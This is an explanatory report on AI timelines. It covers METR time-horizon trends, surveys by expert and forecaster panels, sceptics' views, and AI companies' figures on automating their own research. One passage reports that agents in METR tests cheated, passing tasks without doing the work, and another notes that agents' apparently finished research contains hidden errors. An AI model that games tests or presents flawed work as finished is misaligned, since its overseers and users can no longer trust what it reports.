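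Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the dates. METR finds that the 80% and 50% horizons grow at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from Mythos Preview's 4 hours, it reaches a work-month in early 2028, about eight months after the 50% horizon does.

### From software projects to every computer-based job

METR rejects the claim that a long enough horizon means AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also suit newcomers, because the instructions include everything needed. An employee who already knows a project can often do equivalent work faster, up to ten times faster according to an estimate Naam cites. At that tenfold difference, the horizon would be a tenth as long if it were based on the employee's time. It would then take 3.3 more doublings to reach the same length, or about 13 months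 if the horizon doubles every four months.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through the screen, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but from very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some office task is 100 times shorter than for software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach today's software horizon, which would take more than two years at four months per doubling. A prediction about every computer-based job therefore depends on the slowest of these fields.

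Automatic scoring also restricts what METR can test. Witkin quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do the scoring.

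Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. In June 2026 METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the agent had cheated, and warned that the figures were not robust. Counting such a run as a success credits the agent with work it never did, while counting it as a failure may deny the agent credit for a task it could have done honestly. An employer would care more about how often agents cheat than about how METR scores those runs, since someone would have to catch the cheating.

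AI's 50% horizon can be much shorter on real work, such as research inside OpenAI, than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to these figures, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grew from roughly 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than in METR's tests, but 2.2 hours is about one eighteenth of the work week that METR found for Astra.

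If the horizon for real research tasks kept growing at the same pace from there, it would reach a work-month around May 2029, two years later than in the four-month row of the table. This estimate is very rough because it is based on two groups of tasks over seven months, and researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at the 80% horizon. He estimates it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's test give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. The 50% horizon can still grow faster, because agents can start to succeed at long tasks while still failing at many short ones, much as Opus 4.5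 did in METR's test.

The newest METR tasks test judgement, which automatic scoring tends to leave out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, but plenty of office work also depends on judging questions with no answer key, such as whether a client will accept a proposal.

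For many jobs, the length of tasks isn't the main obstacle. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they don't depend on one another. Similarly, our bookkeeper's year isn't a 2,000-hour project. Her month-end accounts take five days, and if the 20 steps are about equally long, each takes her about two hours. The best horizon for software tasks passed two hours in 2025. If length were all that mattered, an agent could have been doing most of these steps by the end of that year, with someone checking each one before the next began.

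The agent falls short because her information is spread over several programs and nobody has written down which suppliers send duplicate invoices. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon and noted that models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, whose tasks are mostly short. She would therefore learn little about her job from a month-long horizon in 2027. It would mean more for people who work on long, well-specified software projects, including some of the engineers who build AI.

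## What do forecasters outside the companies expect?

Most forecasters outside the AI companies expect AI to take over computer-based work much later than the companies do. Their median dates range from 2028 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The survey question closest to "every computer-based job" appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked it to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters* (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments).

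To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. When the Institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert said 80%. If this does happen, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

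The "if" matters because 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. So this imaginary expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057, seven years later than the usual headline date.

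The standard is demanding because it covers every occupation, but it is surprisingly lenient within each one. An AI that could do 18 of our bookkeeper's 20 month-end steps better than nearly all bookkeepers would pass in her occupation, even if it cost five times her salary and somebody still had to do the other two steps. (In a footnote, the Institute describes AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

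Panelists also had to predict what other panelists would say. Judging by the argument over Brockman's claim about Astra, people may take years to agree that a system is AGI, so the forecast date could be later than the one panelists would give for the technology itself.

The Institute has misreported answers to this kind of question before. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), pointed out the difference. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of panelists to call it rapid, should answer 25% for "rapid". The Institute later corrected its wording.

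### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but researchers answered the survey in December 2024, when the best time horizon was about 40 minutes. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at those venues.

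AI Impacts asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes physical tasks but leaves out any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury. AI Impacts asks other participants when every *occupation* will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

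These are the dates at which the pooled forecast reaches 50%:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answer the two questions, so no individual has given contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigns the questions at random to researchers from the same pool, so a gap of 56 years must come from how people think about the two questions.

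Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and framing contribute. One plausible explanation is that people asked about "every task" imagine one very capable machine, while people asked about "every occupation" go through jobs looking for the hardest to automate. In earlier rounds, AI Impacts encouraged this search for the hardest job by first asking the occupations group about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and having them name one that would be among the last to be automated.

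Suppose there are ten hard occupations and each has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2042. If a single advance would make all ten automatable together, the chance for the whole list is also 50%. If each needs its own separate advance, it is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

For the whole list to have a 50% chance again, each occupation would need a 93% chance, which might take decades longer. Neither picture is obviously right, because office jobs have a lot in common, but AI may need one advance to draft contracts and another to handle the bookkeeper's disputes with suppliers.

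Some participants may also confuse jobs that machines could do with jobs that firms have actually automated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, explain the later date by writing that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question doesn't require deployment, since it asks only what is automatable. If the reviewers can read it that way, busy researchers filling in a survey probably can too. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, and the human authors checked and revised it.)

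Sarma and colleagues find that the framing of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, researchers can give respondents a probability and ask for the year, or give them a year and ask for the probability.

Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each participant gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose one researcher is nearly sure that AI will do every task by 2030 and another is nearly sure it will happen in 2090. The average of their probabilities stays at about 50% for the six decades in between, so almost any year in that period could be reported as the median. Real surveys have many more participants, but they also disagree widely.

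### Easier tests and earlier dates

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and can revise them at any time. On 26 July 2026, its median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

Both questions ask about passing a set of tests rather than doing jobs. For weakly general AI, one system must pass a type of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person), a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and must learn an old video game with limited practice. The harder question requires a long Turing test with images and sound, exams in many subjects, programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car. A system could meet all these requirements without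 being able to close a month's accounts, or fail them because it can't build the car even though it can do every office job.

Metaculus forecasters moved their dates much earlier, and may since have pushed back the date for the harder version, which includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait fell from 50 years to five, even for that version, which in 2025 meant about 2030. The July 2026 median was two years later. Five years is a round number, so the true delay may be smaller, but these figures give no sign that forecasters came to expect an earlier date during a year of rapid progress.

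Forecasts are earlier still under a looser definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of those polled, 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between late 2029 and late 2031.

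Just over half (52.4%) of the same researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from test results instead of asking for opinions. Their group at MIT collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

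"Succeed" here means producing work of minimally sufficient quality, and the researchers included only tasks that a language model could in principle attempt. The success rate for a chain of tasks is also lower than for a single task. If the bookkeeper's 20 steps were independent, an AI would complete the whole month without a failure 8% of the time at an 88% success rate per step, and 54% of the time at 97%.

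The table puts these forecasts beside the companies' dates. The outside dates are medians except for Mertens and colleagues' projection.

| Who | Asked or said | What AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly late 2026 or 2027 |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Fully automate most tasks in white-collar computer work | By August 2027 |
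| Musk, xAI | August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Pass four set tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | Do any remote work that people do | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | Do things that people can't | By 2030 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2026 | Do most text-based tasks acceptably, 88–97% of the time | 2030 |
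| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Pass a harder set of tests and build a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
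| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The fairest comparison is between Amodei's remark about remote work and the Institute's panel, because both concern work done without physical labour. Amodei was 70% or 80% confident that the date would be no later than March 2029, while the median expert's answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. The panel's standard is higher, since AI must beat the best tenth of professionals. But it would be odd if AI matched ordinary remote workers in 2029 and then took more than ten years to overtake the best ones, so most of the gap is probably real disagreement about the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's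 forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI will speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites forecasts from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, but someone who agreed with Clark would have little reason to expect AI that can do office work to take until 2050.

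### How accurate have the outside forecasters been?

On benchmarks and mathematics, outside forecasters have repeatedly been too slow. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked about an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Superforecasters gave the outcome that occurred in July 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. Somebody who had simply said 50% should now get

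$$\frac{0.50}{0.023} \approx 22$$

times as much credit as the superforecasters on this question. By the same method, Amodei's failed prediction about code cost him a factor of about two against a sceptic.

Forecasters also misjudged research mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Claude's part in the proof clearly counts as substantial help, but it doesn't fully settle the 2023 question because Alpöge chose the approach.

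The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative because the panelists made them this year. When the survey began, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam gives 4 hours).

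The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours only in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Taken together, the experts' answers implied that progress would slow sharply after the end of 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run trend, but going from 3.4 to 8 hours between the end of 2026 and 2030 means doubling only about every three years.

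There is no sign of that yet. METR's 50% horizon for recent models reached about 40 hours in September, with Astra. Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly 4 to 8 hours if it is 9% to 19% of its 50% horizon, as for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

We can't tell from one benchmark how far to move the experts' 2050 date for AGI. Suppose METR finds an 80% horizon of eight hours in spring 2027, one year after the survey instead of the four they expected. If all their forecasts are three years too late, AGI moves from 2050 to 2047. If they overestimate every waiting time by a factor of four, the 24-year wait shrinks to six, and AGI arrives in 2032.

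There are good reasons to doubt the larger correction. Companies can train models on problems that a computer can score, so scores on benchmarks of this kind tend to improve sooner than performance on work that a client has to judge. An expert might also have underestimated progress on the benchmark but correctly judged how little that progress would change in an accountancy firm. And the panel's date depends on the last non-physical occupation to be automated, for which software tasks are a poor guide. But a forecaster who chose 2050 because she expected the trend to slow down in 2027 should choose an earlier date if it doesn't.

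The panelists have changed their minds slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Institute twice asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average answer rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

The long-range forecasts still have no track record, because almost none of them can be checked yet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, say progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and they don't choose a date.

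### Three sceptics

LeCun has argued for years that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He says they learn mostly from text, and so lack an internal model of how the world behaves that they could use to plan. As part of this argument, he replied to Musk in November 2026 that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. His reply suggests that it would be evidence against his view if a system built on a language model learned an unfamiliar physical skill about as quickly as a person. LeCun also has a financial interest, since he co-founded a company to develop an alternative. Even if he is right about driving, he could be wrong about bookkeeping, which a machine might learn from a vast number of examples.

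Karpathy's reasons apply more directly to office work. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, because agents couldn't remember what people had taught them and weren't good enough at using computers. He also cited his years running self-driving software at Tesla, where each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) took about as much work as the last. The bookkeeper's AI would need two more nines, cutting its errors from 5% of steps to 0.05%, to finish 99 months in 100 without a mistake. If each nine took two years, she would have four years before the AI reached that level. Karpathy wanted an agent he could use like an employee or an intern, so firms giving agents that role without constant supervision would be evidence against his forecast. Anthropic, his new employer, gives earlier dates than he did.

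Marcus has said most clearly what would count against his view. He argues that language models invent facts and do badly on cases unlike their training data, and that more data and compute won't fix these problems without a different design. In December 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks, including writing legal briefs without invented cases, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus loses if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books, are much harder than ordinary office work, so he could win even if AI can do most computer work by then.

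## How much of their own research do AI companies say AI now does?

If AI sped up its own development, it could take over office work much sooner than most outside forecasters expect, and AI companies say this speedup has begun. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI R&D in August. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as they used to. These figures could all be right because they measure different parts of the work.

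### How a company improves a model

Suppose an AI company wants its next model to make fewer bookkeeping mistakes. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a model improves after training on thousands of invoices with the errors marked. She writes the code and collects the invoices. She then trains two small models, one with the invoices and one without, which can occupy expensive chips for days. Finally, she compares their mistakes and decides whether to try the idea on a larger model, change it or drop it.

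Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the AI R&D cycle into six stages and more than sixty tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have used this scheme to classify what their agents do.

The companies' figures don't all measure the same thing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI R&D. Some measure inputs, such as the share of research spending that goes to compute, while others measure the work itself, such as how researchers divide their time and how many defects are found in what AI produces. To measure progress more directly, they suggest tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed test score. A company that needs half as much as it did a year ago has become twice as efficient.

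One of these metrics can change without the others. A company could spend ten times as much on agents and get ten times as much code without its models improving any faster, because nobody knew what code was worth writing. Its efficiency could also double because of an idea that AI didn't contribute to. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

### Writing the code

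AI does more of the coding than of any other step in AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Redwood Research had put the share at probably near 50% in late 2025, so it seems to have risen a lot in about seven months. Claude's true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and ordinary software generated some of the remaining code. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated 50% of Google's new code.

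Anthropic's engineers still direct Claude and review the results, so writing 80% of the code isn't the same as doing 80% of a programmer's job.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic hadn't thought the problem worth that much of anyone's time, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

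OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, but the averages by type of work range from 25% to 79%. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

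| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating findings | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The last row is surprising because one of OpenAI's most concrete claims concerns this sort of code. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, the company credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve the software that runs its models for users, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. The row and the claim are compatible because engineers can measure the cost of serving a model, so if three out of four attempts fail, they can discard those and keep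 the fourth.

### Running the experiments

Agents look most impressive here on a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

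Anthropic warns against reading this as a real speed-up in training. Even a mediocre programmer can make badly written code many times faster, but experts have already spent years improving a company's main training code. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the 52 alone, because both models started with the same code. But the task had a fixed goal and an automatic score, whereas a researcher has to choose her own goals and work out how to measure progress.

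The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But researchers also got more compute over that period, so they would probably have run more experiments even without AI agents.

The agents' effect on troubleshooting is easier to see. Traffic has declined on an internal channel where OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help. One team stopped holding its support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

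### Deciding what to try next

People still make most of the decisions. When OpenAI classified its agents' work, it found that high-level planning "remained rare", in Help Net Security's words. In November, the company reported that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Russian report breaks this down by team. Researchers in safety and in *post-training*, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, credited people with every main idea. Those in *pre-training*, where a model first learns from huge amounts of data, had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One of them said Codex had suggested important ones.

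These are researchers' opinions about their own work, so they may give people too much credit. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to advertise what its agents can do, so it would presumably have reported more examples of ideas that came from AI if it had them.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude's judgement more directly by giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model ended up no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%.

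The agents spent a total of 800 hours on this, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a researcher would have had to do more work to use it there. A method can do very well on one small test because it suits that test, and it takes judgement to notice this before spending a month on the method.

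Another of Anthropic's experiments used 129 real moments in which a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's ending, then judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5's.

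Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share $w$ of all moments are of the bad kind, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more often than not only when

$$0.64\,w + 0.20\,(1-w) > 0.5,$$

which means that $w$ has to exceed about 68%. Good researchers presumably don't go astray that often. Mythos Preview would therefore be more useful as a second opinion for someone who suspects she is stuck than as her replacement.

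### Adding up the whole job

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a single figure for automation across all its AI R&D. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

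Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. The share of work at level 4, where AI leads, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Roughly another two thirds was at level 3, where AI collaborates, bringing the total at level 3 or above to more than 90%. Anthropic found no area of its R&D in which Claude had reached level 5.

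Anthropic used its own models to rate the records and acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Other companies have no standard method for producing a comparable figure. Epoch AI, which had proposed the scale only three months earlier, calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

The 26% could also rise without AI replacing anyone. Imagine a team that does 100 projects a year by hand. It then uses Claude to lead 35 small extra projects that it would otherwise have skipped. Claude now leads

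$$\frac{35}{135} \approx 26\%$$

of the projects, though people still do all of the original 100. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for this kind of extra work, but probably not enough to explain the whole rise.

OpenAI describes its progress by comparison with a job. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. In the same report, the company said that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours. An agent could thus count as an intern because it sometimes finishes a three-day project, even though it usually needs help with a one-day project. (Human interns need help too, but they tend to ask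 for it. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.)

Both companies also publish figures for how much they use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight hours of human labour, and their total had exceeded the human total only since June. The November report gave a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The median researcher's daily use would have cost an outside customer about $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000.

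This is a huge increase, but it measures inputs to research rather than results. The Free Press Journal reports that "output" for the typical research employee at OpenAI rose 124-fold between December and August. That must refer to the text that agents generate, since nobody claims that OpenAI now does 124 times as much research. Spending is some evidence that agents are useful, because researchers wouldn't keep adding them if they got nothing from them. But researchers don't pay the bill themselves, and list prices are presumably higher than what it costs OpenAI to run its own models.

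Anthropic's hiring may be a more telling sign, since the company pays the salaries. Its junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Engineers now give AI many of the tasks that beginners used to do. But total headcount could stay high for a long time even as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each person can direct more AI.

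### Are the models improving faster?

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff examined training data, compute records and unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure progress. The Indian Express reports that progress on this index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

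Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

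The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train models on. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. If so, part of the acceleration was a return to the company's usual pace.

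Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" of a speed-up there was.

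Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development rose quickly during the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, then 1.9 times from METR. METR's figure was higher than Haiku's because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at the models on sale could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

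Anthropic has also had to decide whether AI has doubled its pace of progress, because its safety policy includes a threshold for this. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two statements and points out that they can both be true, since the first concerns a single model.

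The second statement is partly a forecast, so it isn't strong evidence that AI has already doubled the pace. METR's estimate of AI's contribution rises about 60%, from 1.2 to 1.9. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change.

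OpenAI's progress seems to have sped up less. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same index, according to the Russian report. That is about 17% faster than the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. Coding agents were already helping during the period Epoch measured, so the difference would look larger against an older baseline. Naam is more pessimistic because he found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was falling behind METR's trend.

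thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI also published how the *perplexity* of its models in pre-training had improved over the years, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is much closer to a measure of progress than a count of agents, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from researchers or extra compute.

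### Why staff report 12 times and the models show twice

These are the main multiples that Anthropic and METR have reported.

| What grew | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program (April 2026) | About 52 | The starting code |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity (October 2026) | About 12 | Working without AI |
| Code merged per engineer (second quarter of 2026) | 8 | 2024 |
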